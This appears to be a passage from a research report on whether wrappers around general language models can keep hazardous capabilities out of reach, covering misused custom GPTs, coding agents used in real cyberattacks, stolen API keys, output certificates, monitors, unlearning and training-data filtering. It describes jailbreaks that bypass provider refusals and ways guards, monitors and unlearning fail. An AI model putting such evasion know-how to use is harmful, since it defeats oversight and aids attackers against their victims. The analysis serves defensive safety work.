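The category names make many of the products sound worse than they are. Many of the "economic harm" products gave betting tips, and many of the "fraud" products disguised AI-written text. In four hours, one maker published 97 products for getting past AI-text detectors. The answer rates are for questions that makers chose to show off their products, so they don't measure how often a custom GPT would answer a harmful question in general.

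About 80% of the tested products used no tools in at least one conversation. In those conversations, the model's answers drew only on its training and the maker's instructions. A maker's instructions sometimes get the model to answer questions it would otherwise refuse. Shen and colleagues put one product's suggested question, about crossing borders illegally, to both the product and plain GPT-4o, and only the product answered. When they extracted the product's instructions, they found a jailbreak. The model was already able to answer the question, and the jailbreak bypassed its provider's attempt to prevent such answers. This single case study doesn't show how many of the other products relied on jailbreaks.

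Other hazards came entirely from the wrapper. The few products that fetched their content from outside services answered every question in the illegal activity category, 23 percentage points more than products without tools. That figure rests on very few conversations, as only 49 in the whole study used outside services alone. The researchers also found 446 custom GPTs linked to 50 web domains that security scanners had flagged, mostly for phishing or malware. These links appeared beside the maker's name, so a better model would not remove them.

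Shen and colleagues reported 1,804 misused products to OpenAI on 11 September 2024, and 1,316 of them were gone from the store two weeks later. When Rodriguez and colleagues tried to report hundreds of products, OpenAI asked them to report each one separately on a public form. This wasn't feasible, and only seven products disappeared in the two weeks they monitored. OpenAI can remove these products because it runs the store, but most product makers put their assistants on their own websites.

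### Coding tools in real attacks

The evidence for coding products includes actual attacks. Much of it concerns Claude Code, a coding agent that can write and run programs. Anthropic makes both Claude Code and its underlying model, so these cases don't involve an outside product maker, but they do show what happens when people misuse a tool sold for ordinary programming.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) described a criminal who used Claude Code to steal personal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services. The criminal threatened to publish the data and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. Claude Code helped break into networks, chose which data to take and worked out how much each victim could pay. Anthropic banned the accounts and built a classifier to catch similar activity.

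A larger case followed within months. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity and traced it to a group that it believes with high confidence was sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude Code to try to break into about thirty technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases. The AI did 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. It also made mistakes, such as inventing passwords and presenting public information as secret. Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the operation, banning accounts and notifying victims as it went.

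Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a Russian-speaking espionage group used customised Claude Code workflows for most stages of its attacks, while its human operator mainly adjusted the workflows. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them connected with Ukraine's government and armed forces. It took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. The attackers in these cases used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models, Claude Fable and Mythos.

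Attackers have also combined products from different providers. In June, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* that a novice had breached 14 companies with the help of Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The hacker still lacked skill in other areas and left serious holes in the operation. This is a trade press report, but it fits what Anthropic has described.

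### Does the choice of product matter to an attacker?

The best evidence on this question comes from *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had identified them. About 67% of the accounts had used Claude to develop malware, and only 6.5% had used it to move through a network after breaking in.

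Of these users, 80% had misused Claude Code. This figure may overstate Claude Code's share of all misuse, because the researchers chose accounts with enough detail to analyse, and an agent that runs commands probably leaves more detail than a chat. A coding agent is also the most convenient product for this kind of misuse.

Guru and colleagues gave each user a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the user posed, how much the model could contribute and the actual or potential damage. Scores were statistically indistinguishable between people who used only the chat product, only the coding agent or only direct access to the model, which is a little surprising because the formula adds points for coding agents and direct access. This result suggests that a serious attacker can get valuable help from the same models through quite different products, which is consistent with the help coming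 mainly from the model.

The software around the model still mattered in the espionage campaign of 2025, which received the maximum score of 100. The group used about 30 attack techniques, and dozens of medium-risk users used at least as many. Unlike them, the group had built a system around Claude Code, in effect its own wrapper, that carried an attack from one stage to the next with little human help.

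Providers have disagreed about how much uplift such attackers get. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) said that attackers were using AI to speed up old methods and were not gaining new offensive abilities from its models. Anthropic's 2026 report describes individuals running campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. The two accounts are closer than they sound, because doing a team's work alone is a large uplift even if every method is old. OpenAI's assessment may also be out of date. In May 2026 Google reported that, for the first time, it had seen an attacker with an exploit it believed AI had helped develop for a previously unknown flaw, though it did not connect the exploit to a coding product.

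None of these reports compares attackers who had AI with similar attackers who didn't, so their statements about uplift are expert judgements. The companies also have an interest in appearing vigilant and can describe only the attacks they noticed. Guru and colleagues found that the share of users with at least medium risk rose from 33% to 56% between the first and second halves of their year, but they accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. The basic facts of the attacks are harder to doubt, since a company gains little by inventing break-ins carried out with its own product.

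Much of the programming in these attacks would be within the normal scope of any coding assistant, so restricting the assistant's topics would have done little to stop it.

### Using the model without the product

Some attackers bypass the product. When a shop's assistant sends a customer's question to the provider, it includes an *API key*, a secret code that identifies the shop's account. Anyone who obtains the key can send requests directly to the model, avoiding the shop's instructions, filters and topic restriction.

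Anthropic's 2026 report describes an established trade in AI keys. Companies often expose them by accident in mobile apps, websites and chatbots, and criminals search for them constantly. In the spring of 2026, a lone French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media organisations and think tanks, and ran the whole campaign on stolen keys for a month. Criminals who broke into other companies' systems used the AI keys they found there for further attacks.

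The provider's safeguards still apply to requests made with a stolen key, but the shop pays for those requests, and they appear to come from the shop. The shop therefore has to keep the key out of anything it sends to customers, cap spending on the account and watch for unusual use. Testing the assistant's conversations would not reveal a leaked key.

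## Can any wrapper keep a hazardous capability out of reach?

Suppose the shop keeps its key secret, so customers can reach the model only through its assistant. The topic restrictions that Lei and colleagues tested had no guarantee of working, and most of them failed at times. A few other designs do have such a guarantee, and they are the best counterexamples to the claim that a product maker can't limit what its product inherits.

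### A mathematical limit on off-topic answers

*Domain certification* limits how likely a product is to give a forbidden answer, whatever the user types. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) developed it in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* for products such as a health service's chatbot, which should discuss only health even when a user asks for help with tax fraud.

They begin with a single answer. Let M(*y*|*x*) be the probability that a product M returns exactly the text *y* after the user types *x*. The product has an *atomic certificate* of size ε for *y* if

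M(*y*|*x*) ≤ ε for every possible *x*

Because *x* can be anything, this covers jailbreaks that nobody has invented yet. A product has a *domain certificate* of size ε for a set of forbidden answers if every answer in the set has an atomic certificate no larger than ε.

Their method, VALID, uses two models. L is the large general-purpose model. G, the *guide*, is a small model that the product maker trains from scratch on text about the product's own subject, such as sofas, deliveries and refunds. The product then works like this:

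1. L writes an answer *y* to the user's message *x*. The answer is *N* tokens long (tokens are the words and pieces of words that models work with).
2. The product looks up L(*y*|*x*), the probability that L gave to this answer, and G(*y*), the probability that G gives to the same text. G never sees the user's message.
3. If log₂(L(*y*|*x*) / G(*y*)) ≤ *kN*, the product returns the answer. The maker chooses *k*, and a smaller *k* is stricter.
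4. Otherwise L tries again, up to *T* attempts in total. If every attempt fails, the product declines to answer.

For every message *x* and every answer *y*, this gives

M(*y*|*x*) ≤ 2ᵏᴺ · *T* · G(*y*)

If *y* fails the test in step 3, the product never returns it, so the bound holds. If *y* passes, rearranging the test gives L(*y*|*x*) ≤ 2ᵏᴺ · G(*y*). Each attempt produces *y* with probability L(*y*|*x*), and there are at most *T* attempts, so the chance of returning *y* is at most *T* · L(*y*|*x*), which is at most 2ᵏᴺ · *T* · G(*y*).

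The user's message does not appear on the right-hand side, so an attacker can influence L but not G. A message that makes L almost certain to give the dangerous answer also raises L(*y*|*x*), which gets the answer rejected. An answer that is very unlikely under G can get through only if it is also very unlikely under L.

### Why it suits a shop better than a coding assistant

How useful the bound is depends on G. The table compares text to which the guide assigns low probability with text to which it assigns high probability. Both cases use an answer of 100 tokens, with *k* = 4 and *T* = 1, so 2ᵏᴺ = 2⁴⁰⁰.

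| | Strange to the guide | Familiar to the guide |
|---|---|---|
| Probability per token | 2⁻¹⁰ (about 1 in 1,000) | 2⁻³ (1 in 8) |
| G(*y*) | 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ | 2⁻³⁰⁰ |
| Bound on M(*y*\|*x*) | 2⁴⁰⁰ · 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ = 2⁻⁶⁰⁰ | 2⁴⁰⁰ · 2⁻³⁰⁰ = 2¹⁰⁰ |

The first bound is so small that the product will in practice never return that answer. The second doesn't limit the answer's probability, because no probability can exceed 1. With *k* = 4, the bound reaches 1 when the average probability per token is 1 in 16.

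For the furniture shop, dangerous text should fall in the first column, because a guide trained only on furniture text will assign a very low probability to a page of virology. A coding assistant's guide has to assign a high probability to program code and descriptions of security flaws, or the assistant couldn't do its job, so a working exploit may well fall in the second column. An assistant for biologists has the same problem with pathogens. VALID therefore works against hazards outside a product's domain but does little about those within it.

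Even for the shop, the certificate covers each forbidden answer separately. A user who wants dangerous help doesn't care about the exact wording, so the shop would like to limit the total probability of all forbidden answers. Emde and colleagues explain that they can't compute this total because the forbidden set is enormous and nobody can describe it precisely. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 2¹⁵⁶¹ possible texts of 100 tokens. If 2⁶⁰⁰ of them were dangerous and each had the bound of 2⁻⁶⁰⁰, the bounds would add up to 1 and guarantee nothing. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) faces the same obstacle even for a single prompt, so it estimates upper and lower limits on the total probability of a harmful answer instead of calculating it.

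This gap may be less serious than it looks from the numbers. To exploit it, an attacker would need L to spread its probability over a vast number of dangerous texts, each very unlikely, and models don't normally do that. But this is an expectation about how models behave, which the certificate doesn't guarantee.

### What the certificate costs

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. The medical version is the closest to a real assistant. L was Llama-3-8B, and the guide was about a fortieth the size of L and trained on roughly 200,000 medical questions and answers. They used general knowledge questions on subjects such as geography as off-topic material.

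They first set *k* so that the product would wrongly reject 10% of legitimate answers. The results at that setting were strong for a guide with so little ability of its own. In all three subjects, 95% of the off-topic answers had a certificate below 10⁻¹⁰. In the medical version, the certificate for the median off-topic answer was about 24 orders of magnitude below the probability that the unprotected model gave that answer.

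A domain certificate is harder to get, because the worst forbidden answer in the test set determines it. A certificate of 10⁻⁵ required rejecting 15% of legitimate answers. On PubMedQA, a standard set of medical research questions, the model scored 73.4% without VALID, 66.7% with a certificate of 10⁻⁵ and 47.7% with one of 10⁻¹⁰.

Emde and colleagues suggest that a product handling ten requests a second, whose maker can tolerate one forbidden answer a year, needs a certificate of about 10⁻⁹. Such a product answers some 315 million requests a year, so a certificate of 10⁻⁵ would still allow a particular forbidden answer to appear up to 3,150 times a year. Tightening the certificate to 10⁻¹⁰ loses more than a third of the correct answers. Letting L make five attempts roughly halved the rate of wrong rejections over most of the range they tested and loosened the bound only fivefold.

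The medical test also left out the hardest cases. To keep the two subjects apart, the researchers removed off-topic articles about antibiotics, bacteria, infection and immunology. That makes sense for measuring whether a medical assistant avoids geography, but these subjects are the closest to biological hazards. The results therefore don't show how well VALID would keep a medical assistant away from those hazards.

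The guide has other weaknesses. It scores an answer without the question, so a tax assistant that correctly tells people to file a return "once a year" might give the same reply to someone who asks how often to shower. It also can't reliably tell a sentence from its opposite. Emde and colleagues accept that VALID is probably better at "shushing" a model than at aligning it. A company that only wants a model to stay silent about pathogens can accept that limitation, but it needs enough clean text to train a guide and access to L's probabilities, which the provider of a closed model may not disclose.

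### Products that can only choose from a list

A simpler design gives a stronger guarantee. Suppose the shop uses the model only to sort incoming emails under eight labels, such as "refund", "delivery" and "other". The shop's code checks the model's output and replaces anything that isn't one of the eight labels with "other". A *bit* is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question. Someone who sees the label learns at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits per email, however much information about pathogens the model contains.

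Three bits per email can add up. A page of 3,000 characters, at the usual eight bits each, is 24,000 bits and would take 8,000 emails. Compression might reduce that to about 1,000, but the model would also have to follow the scheme without mistakes, and the shop could limit how many emails it sorts for each sender. Even three bits may be valuable, though, to an expert who is stuck between eight options. The three-bit limit also assumes that the sender sees only the label, so an error message that repeats some of the model's text would break the guarantee.

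Snover's *AI Safety Is a Category Error* presents the extreme case, an application from a television comedy that classifies a picture as "HotDog" or "Not HotDog". However intelligent the model is, the system can only return one of those two labels. Snover concludes that safety is a property of systems and never of their components.

The example is convincing, but the application is safe mainly because it can return only two outputs, and its harmless purpose adds very little. If it also explained in free text how it identified hot dogs, its purpose would be just as harmless, but it would inherit any hazardous capability that users could elicit from the model through those explanations.

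The list can be much longer than eight. A shop could have a large model draft 500 replies to common questions, have staff read and correct them, and then let the assistant only choose among them. The shop's own code could fill in order numbers and delivery dates from its records. The model's text would be written before any customer was present, and each reply would carry at most nine bits.

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) show in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that, in principle, for any fixed pattern of use, some finite list of approved outputs blocks every forbidden answer and blocks permitted ones as rarely as the maker likes. That list may be short for a shop whose customers mostly ask about delivery, but it would be far too long to compile for an assistant that people use to write letters or discuss their plans.

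### What free text, code and tools give up

Once the model writes its own answers, the shop can no longer rely on a list of answers checked in advance. A 100-token answer can carry up to 1,561 bits, so there are too many possible answers for anyone to read. The shop needs a guard that checks whether each new answer is dangerous.

Amer and colleagues prove that, for a model that can produce any text, a perfect guard exists if and only if the rule it enforces is *decidable*. A perfect guard blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one, and a rule is decidable if an algorithm can always correctly determine whether a text breaks it. A ban on certain phrases is decidable because a program can search for them. But someone can give dangerous help without using any particular phrase, and banning every phrase with a dangerous use would block many harmless answers.

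Screening code for harm has a fundamental limit. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop running. It follows that no algorithm can tell from the text of every program whether it will ever perform a harmful action, because a program might run another computation first and do harm only if that computation finishes. A guard could still block all code, or accept only restricted programs that are certain to finish within a known number of steps, but customers of a coding assistant would find either limit hard to accept.

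Real products limit the length of their answers, so the set of possible answers is finite. Amer and colleagues point out that a perfect guard then exists for any fixed rule. It could be a gigantic table that gives the right verdict for each text. Their theorem therefore doesn't rule out a good guard for a product with limited outputs, and it gives no minimum error rate. But the shop has no way to write that table, or even to state the rule it should follow.

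Adding tools can undo the limits of a closed design. If the assistant's only tool looks up an order by number, the shop can check the number before the tool runs. But adding a tool that sends emails written by the model lets the assistant produce free text again. A tool that runs commands on a computer allows an even wider range of actions. *HazardAuditor* (2026) argues that judging each message or action in isolation is not enough for agents that use browsers, terminals and files, because the evidence of harm accumulates as the agent works.

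### Monitors that stop a product while it runs

Engineers who can't verify a component often add a simpler device that detects problems and intervenes. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) recommend the same for AI. Engineers would treat models as untrusted black boxes, check them from outside, and use several layers of defence so that no single failure causes an accident. Bloomfield and Rushby consider it intractable to make the model itself trustworthy.

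Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, built such a monitor for software that detects pedestrians. They wrote the safety requirement in a formal language for signals that change over time. It states that while a pedestrian is within 30 metres ahead of the car, the detector must report the pedestrian with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of video frames. A program then turned this rule into a monitor that used less than 0.1% as much processor time as the detector.

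In 100 ordinary simulated drives, the monitor raised no false alarms. In another 100 with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector broke the requirement 31 times without any sign of a problem, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. It missed the other two because the detector had confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, and the rule covered only confidence and consistency.

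Yang and Wang propose a further rule that the system must never label a real pedestrian as a statue. But a monitor can enforce this rule only if it can identify real pedestrians, which was the detector's job. A second sensor might help a car do this. Monitoring text is harder, because the monitor would have to recognise dangerous help in any wording.

Monitors do better when the danger lies in an action. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can be perfect if someone has listed the harmful actions and the monitor can detect every action and stop it before it happens. The code that blocks refunds above £500 is a monitor of this kind. A coding assistant that runs programs could have one too. If the assistant is allowed to connect only to the customer's test server, a monitor can block every other connection without analysing the program that attempts it.

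That would prevent the assistant from attacking other people's computers itself, which is one part of its hazard. It would not stop a customer from copying an exploit out of the conversation and running it somewhere the monitor doesn't cover. In that case, delivering the text is the harmful event, and Amer and colleagues show that a monitor then has to solve the same problem as a guard. If no algorithm can decide which texts are forbidden, monitoring the product as it runs doesn't help.

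Strict monitoring also makes agents less useful. *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) monitored agents doing physical tasks and intervened when the estimated chance of staying safe fell too low. One version cut unsafe behaviour by 65%, and the agents still completed 80% of the tasks they had completed without it. A stricter version cut unsafe behaviour by 94%, but the agents completed fewer tasks.

### The missing description of dangerous text

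Bloomfield and Rushby recognise that when a product is little more than a wrapper around a general model, its correctness is hard to specify or check. The hazard may also come from what the system can do when nothing has failed, and their examples are assistance with biological weapons and with cyberattacks. They still recommend external checks, but nobody has yet specified precisely what the checks should detect for these hazards.

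In *SpecGuard*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to write formal rules for which conversations count as a jailbreak. They note that engineers who formalise the rules for a driverless car can start from traffic law, but nobody had written equivalent rules for jailbreaks. They defined 15 facts that a monitor can record about each exchange, such as whether the user has a harmful objective and whether the assistant effectively refused. Ten logical rules define which combinations of these facts are violations, including some that develop over two consecutive exchanges.

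SpecGuard detected more multi-turn jailbreaks than the open-source classifiers in its tests, and for each alarm it can show which rule applied and why. Its logic is exact, but the facts it relies on come from 52 pieces of software that match patterns in text, with six more to connect the results. If this software misses a harmful objective because the wording is unfamiliar, SpecGuard will raise no alarm, even though its logic is working correctly.

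*Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to work without the missing description. A text classifier converts each message into a long list of numbers before classifying it. The researchers recorded these numbers for 10,000 toxic statements, drew a box around them, and checked mathematically whether the classifier would flag every point in the box. The three classifiers they trained for this purpose did well in ordinary tests, but none passed this check, whether the researchers used one large box or several smaller ones.

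This is weaker evidence of real gaps than it may seem, because a box around a cloud of points also contains empty space. The researchers could not turn the points that the classifiers missed back into text, so there may be no actual message behind them. For the largest classifier, a single box contained only 23% of the toxic statements the researchers had held back. So even if a classifier had passed, the guarantee would have covered only the box, and dangerous messages can fall outside it.

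### A small model trained for one job

The shop could also give up the general-purpose model. A model trained from scratch on furniture conversations alone would never have learned virology, so a jailbreak couldn't extract it. Benthall and Clark advise replacing the large model once a company has defined its goals, which could lead a company to do this. The guide in VALID is already such a model, so it is unclear why the shop needs the large one.

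Emde and colleagues answer that the guide would be much worse at the job. They compared the two kinds of model on an artificial task, sorting strings of numbers. A small model trained only on this task produced a valid result 60% to 67% of the time, while a general model trained on several related tasks did so 91% to 93% of the time. The general model was also larger and had seen four times as many examples, so the comparison isn't quite fair to narrow training and doesn't show how much of the gap would remain between models of equal size.

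The gap is probably wide for conversation. Customers make spelling mistakes, change their minds and mention things that have nothing to do with furniture, and a model learns to handle this from a lot of varied text. A narrow model is much more promising for jobs like sorting emails or choosing among prepared replies, where it only has to recognise what a customer wants.

Many small models are general-purpose, and fine-tuning doesn't change that. Whether a model is narrow depends on everything it has ever learned from, which is also why a provider might filter its training data. Even narrow training doesn't remove hazards within the model's own domain. A model trained only to find flaws in programs would still find them for an attacker.

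### When a wrapper does bound the hazard

A wrapper can limit an inherited hazard if its maker can control everything the product outputs without having to judge whether free text is dangerous. The designs do this in different ways, and each has a drawback. The design in the last row replaces the general-purpose model, so it is an alternative to a wrapper.

| Design | What must be true | What the product loses |
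|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of outputs | Code enforces the list, and someone has checked every item on it | Answers to questions that nobody foresaw |
| VALID | Dangerous text is very unlike the product's normal text, and the maker can obtain the model's probabilities | Some correct answers, and any guarantee about the forbidden set as a whole |
| Monitor on actions | The maker can list the harmful actions, and the monitor can see and stop each one | Tools with open-ended effects (advice stays uncovered) |
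| Purpose-trained model | None of the training text teaches the dangerous ability | Fluency and general knowledge |

The furniture shop can meet these conditions if it accepts a more limited assistant. One that chooses among 500 checked replies, looks up orders and hands everything else to staff would probably satisfy most customers and be cheaper to test than a free-text assistant. The coding assistant can't be limited nearly as much. It can restrict what its own programs connect to, but its customers pay for new code and explanations of flaws, which can't be chosen from a list of checked replies.

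The guarantee also has to cover every route by which the model's output can reach a user. If the shop later let the same model freely write personal messages for gift cards, a customer could try to use that feature to get text the assistant would never output.

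## What can be removed from the model itself?

A wrapper can at best block access to a dangerous capability. Removing it requires changing the model's weights, and only the provider can do that for a closed model.

Siddiqui and colleagues sort methods for dealing with a model's hazardous capabilities by whether they remove a capability or only suppress it. Every product built on the model inherits a suppressed capability, and each product gives users another chance to get past the suppression. Removing the capability keeps it out of all these products, including those whose makers have never thought about pathogens.

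A removed capability and a hidden one look the same from outside, because in both cases the model fails to give dangerous help. Siddiqui and colleagues call it an open problem to certify that a capability is absent rather than hidden. In practice, it is reasonable to call a capability removed if restoring it takes about as much work as teaching it to a model that never learned the material.

### Refusal training

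In refusal training, the provider further trains a finished model on dangerous requests paired with refusals. It may add preference training, which rewards the better of two answers. The training changes the weights slightly, making refusal the likely answer to requests that resemble the examples. The information about pathogens remains in the model, and Siddiqui and colleagues classify both kinds of training as suppression.

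Providers measure the result by how often the model breaks their rules. In *Preventing AI Misuse*, Clifford reports that OpenAI reduced rule-breaking answers by 82% in GPT-4 after six months of safety work, and that users jailbroke it within 24 hours of release. Newer models do much better, but the method can still fail by accident, as SecureBio found with an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra.

The main cost of refusal training is that the model has to generalise from examples, so it also turns down some harmless requests.

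### Unlearning

*Unlearning* is further training meant to make a finished model lose particular knowledge. The provider needs two collections of text, a *forget set* on the hazardous subject and a *retain set* of ordinary material. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, describe a leading method called RMU. Let *h*(*x*) be the model's internal activity as it reads text *x*, and *h*₀(*x*) the original model's activity for the same text. For hazardous text *f* and ordinary text *k*, training makes this quantity as small as possible:

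‖*h*(*f*) − *r*‖² + *α*‖*h*(*k*) − *h*₀(*k*)‖²

Here *r* is a random direction. The first term pushes the model's activity on hazardous text towards something meaningless, and the second keeps its activity on ordinary text unchanged. The number *α* sets the balance between them.

The usual test of unlearning is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, according to *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026). The questions are harmless in themselves but close to hazardous knowledge. Each has four options, so guessing scores 25%. Researchers usually check general ability with MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects from law to physics. Ideally, unlearning would lower the WMDP score to 25% and leave the MMLU score unchanged.

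Unfortunately, a model can get that result without losing any knowledge. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) reports an experiment on Zephyr-7B that left all 7 billion of the model's weights unchanged and only redirected its internal activity while it ran. Its score on the cybersecurity questions fell from 43.1% to 26.5%, while its MMLU score fell only from 58.9% to 58.1%. The scores alone would suggest that the cybersecurity knowledge was almost gone, but all of it was still in the weights.

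Methods that do change the weights have the same problem. Researchers have repeatedly restored hazardous knowledge that unlearning seemed to have erased, often with little effort. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, cites an earlier evaluation that concluded that unlearning was not meaningfully more robust than ordinary safety training, because both mostly hide knowledge. An unlearned capability should therefore count as inherited unless the provider has strong evidence that it is gone.

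Newer methods hold up better. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports one stress test in which Zephyr-7B answered 36% of the WMDP biology questions correctly with a strengthened method, compared with 63% with the standard method it was based on. Guessing would get 25% right.

Unlearning can also damage abilities the provider wants to keep. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) finds a clear trade-off between removing hazardous knowledge and preserving general ability. In the experiments of *AGT^AO* (2026), removing cybersecurity knowledge with one existing method cut a model's score in college computer science to 15%, worse than guessing. The paper's own method left it at 51%, about where it started. The survey describes a less visible problem, in which the model answers harmless questions less well because they contain words from the forget set. A veterinary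 clinic's AI assistant, for example, might become unreliable whenever a customer named a virus.

### Filtering the training data

A provider can instead keep the hazardous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. The most detailed public test is by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*. They worked as follows:

1. A language model picked out technical terms from 15,231 scientific papers on hazardous biology. After a second check, the list had 6,178 terms.
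2. A program searched every document in the training data for these terms. More than 91% of the documents had fewer than two and went straight through.
3. Under the strict filter, the researchers discarded the rest. Under a lighter one, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents for the last stage of training and let the harmless ones back in.
4. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens of the remaining text.

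Even when they used the classifier throughout, filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

The researchers also had to fix the test, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original WMDP biology questions. In one version, they dropped every question that three other models could all answer from the options alone. In a second, they never showed the model the four options together and instead checked which one it assigned the highest probability. Guessing scores 25% on both versions.

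| | Hazard score, options shown | Hazard score, options hidden | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strict filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Lighter filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

With the answer options hidden, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. They did better with the options shown, perhaps because they had learned general tricks for multiple-choice tests. Filtering reduced general ability little or not at all.

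Filtering's advantage over unlearning appeared when the researchers tried to teach the models the missing material. The filtered models withstood up to 300 million tokens of text on the hazardous subjects, more than ten times as much as models with the best safeguards added after training. Ordinary fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't raise the filtered models' hazard scores, which is reassuring for a product maker that wants to fine-tune a model on its own conversations without restoring hazardous knowledge.

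However, these models were weak. The unfiltered model scored 43% on questions where Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size, scores about 65%. The experiment shows that filtering works when there is fairly little to keep out, but it is weaker evidence about a model with the biological knowledge of GPT-6.2 Astra.

Anthropic has run its own experiment. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to remove material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained a model from scratch. Its hazard score fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They describe this as a 33% reduction because they count only the part above guessing:

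(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33

Two-thirds of the model's advantage over guessing therefore remained. General knowledge, code and prose showed no significant loss. Surprisingly, the hazard score rose slightly when the researchers added their most accurate classifier as a second check. They had measured its accuracy on artificial documents, which may differ too much from real training data.

Product makers would struggle to find out how much a model's training data was filtered, or which of two models would pass on fewer hazardous capabilities. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI's statement that it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the training data for an open-weight model. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for personal data and sexual content, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms for future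 training. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that none of the leading developers had said precisely what they filtered, how much, or how well it worked.

### How much a filter has to catch

Siddiqui and colleagues point out that filtering depends on finding nearly all the data that contributes to a capability. The word list in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the relevant documents in a test set, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. To miss so few, the strict filter removed more than 8% of the training data. A filter that misses 2% would still let through 20,000 of a million relevant documents.

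Models can learn from small amounts of text that filtering leaves behind. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents, picked up basic French from short phrases quoted in them. They therefore filtered individual tokens, so that a news article about an outbreak could stay in the training data but the model would learn nothing from its medical passages.

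The researchers tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving biology, using medicine as a stand-in because their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, were too small to show dangerous abilities. At the largest size, an unfiltered model needed only about 1/7,000 of the training computation to predict medical text as well as the token-filtered model, compared with about 1/30 to match a model trained with whole documents filtered out. The token-filtered model scored close to guessing on two medical exams, did slightly worse in biology and showed no measurable loss in other subjects.

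The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging for the much larger models that providers sell. But a small rise in the labelling error rate made the filter much less effective, and even the best classifier disagreed with the reference labels for about 11% of tokens. Rathi and Radford also warn that the trend could reverse, because a very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

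Besides filtering, a provider can train the model against the unwanted subject. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, alternated normal training on filtered text with steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text. Training a billion-weight model to match an unfiltered one on medicine then took more than 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone. This test also used medicine, and nobody knows yet whether the factor would be similar for a leading model and a real hazard.

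A provider can combine data filtering with refusal training, though how well this works depends on the kind of filter. Some researchers had worried that a model that knew nothing about a subject couldn't learn to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford gave their models the same refusal training and found that the one trained without medical tokens refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing more non-medical questions. The model trained on filtered documents was worse at distinguishing medical questions from non-medical ones.

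### Knowledge that returns through the product

A model that lacks some knowledge can still use it when a product supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about hazardous biology and gave the models a passage containing the answer to each one. The filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered one. Adding circuit breakers, which disrupt how a model processes hazardous text, made it harder for them to use the passages.

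This hardly matters for the furniture shop, because its files are about sofas. Filtering the model's training data gives much less protection to a research assistant that searches scientific papers. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone with access to a search tool could use it without the model, so the model may add little help. That seems right for a fact that anyone can look up, but it is less convincing when the model finds ten papers, works out which of them agree and explains them to a beginner.

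A model may also infer information that its provider removed. Siddiqui and colleagues warn that it could combine harmless facts into dangerous ones, which makes it hard to guarantee that a removed capability will never come back. Better reasoning makes this problem worse, so a filter that is adequate for this year's model might not be adequate for next year's, even if both learn from the same text.

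Even a perfect filter would leave a provider with a commercial problem. Vaccine researchers need virology, and a single model cannot include that knowledge for them and leave it out for everyone else.

### Confining knowledge to removable parts

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes GRAM, a method meant to produce several models from one training run. GRAM adds *modules*, small groups of extra neurons, to every layer of a model, with one module for each sensitive subject. Training on general text updates the general weights as usual. When the model trains on a virology paper, it uses both the general weights and the virology module, but training always updates the module and updates the general weights only some of the time. Knowledge of virology therefore tends to collect in the module. The provider can delete that module for most customers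 and keep it for a vaccine laboratory.

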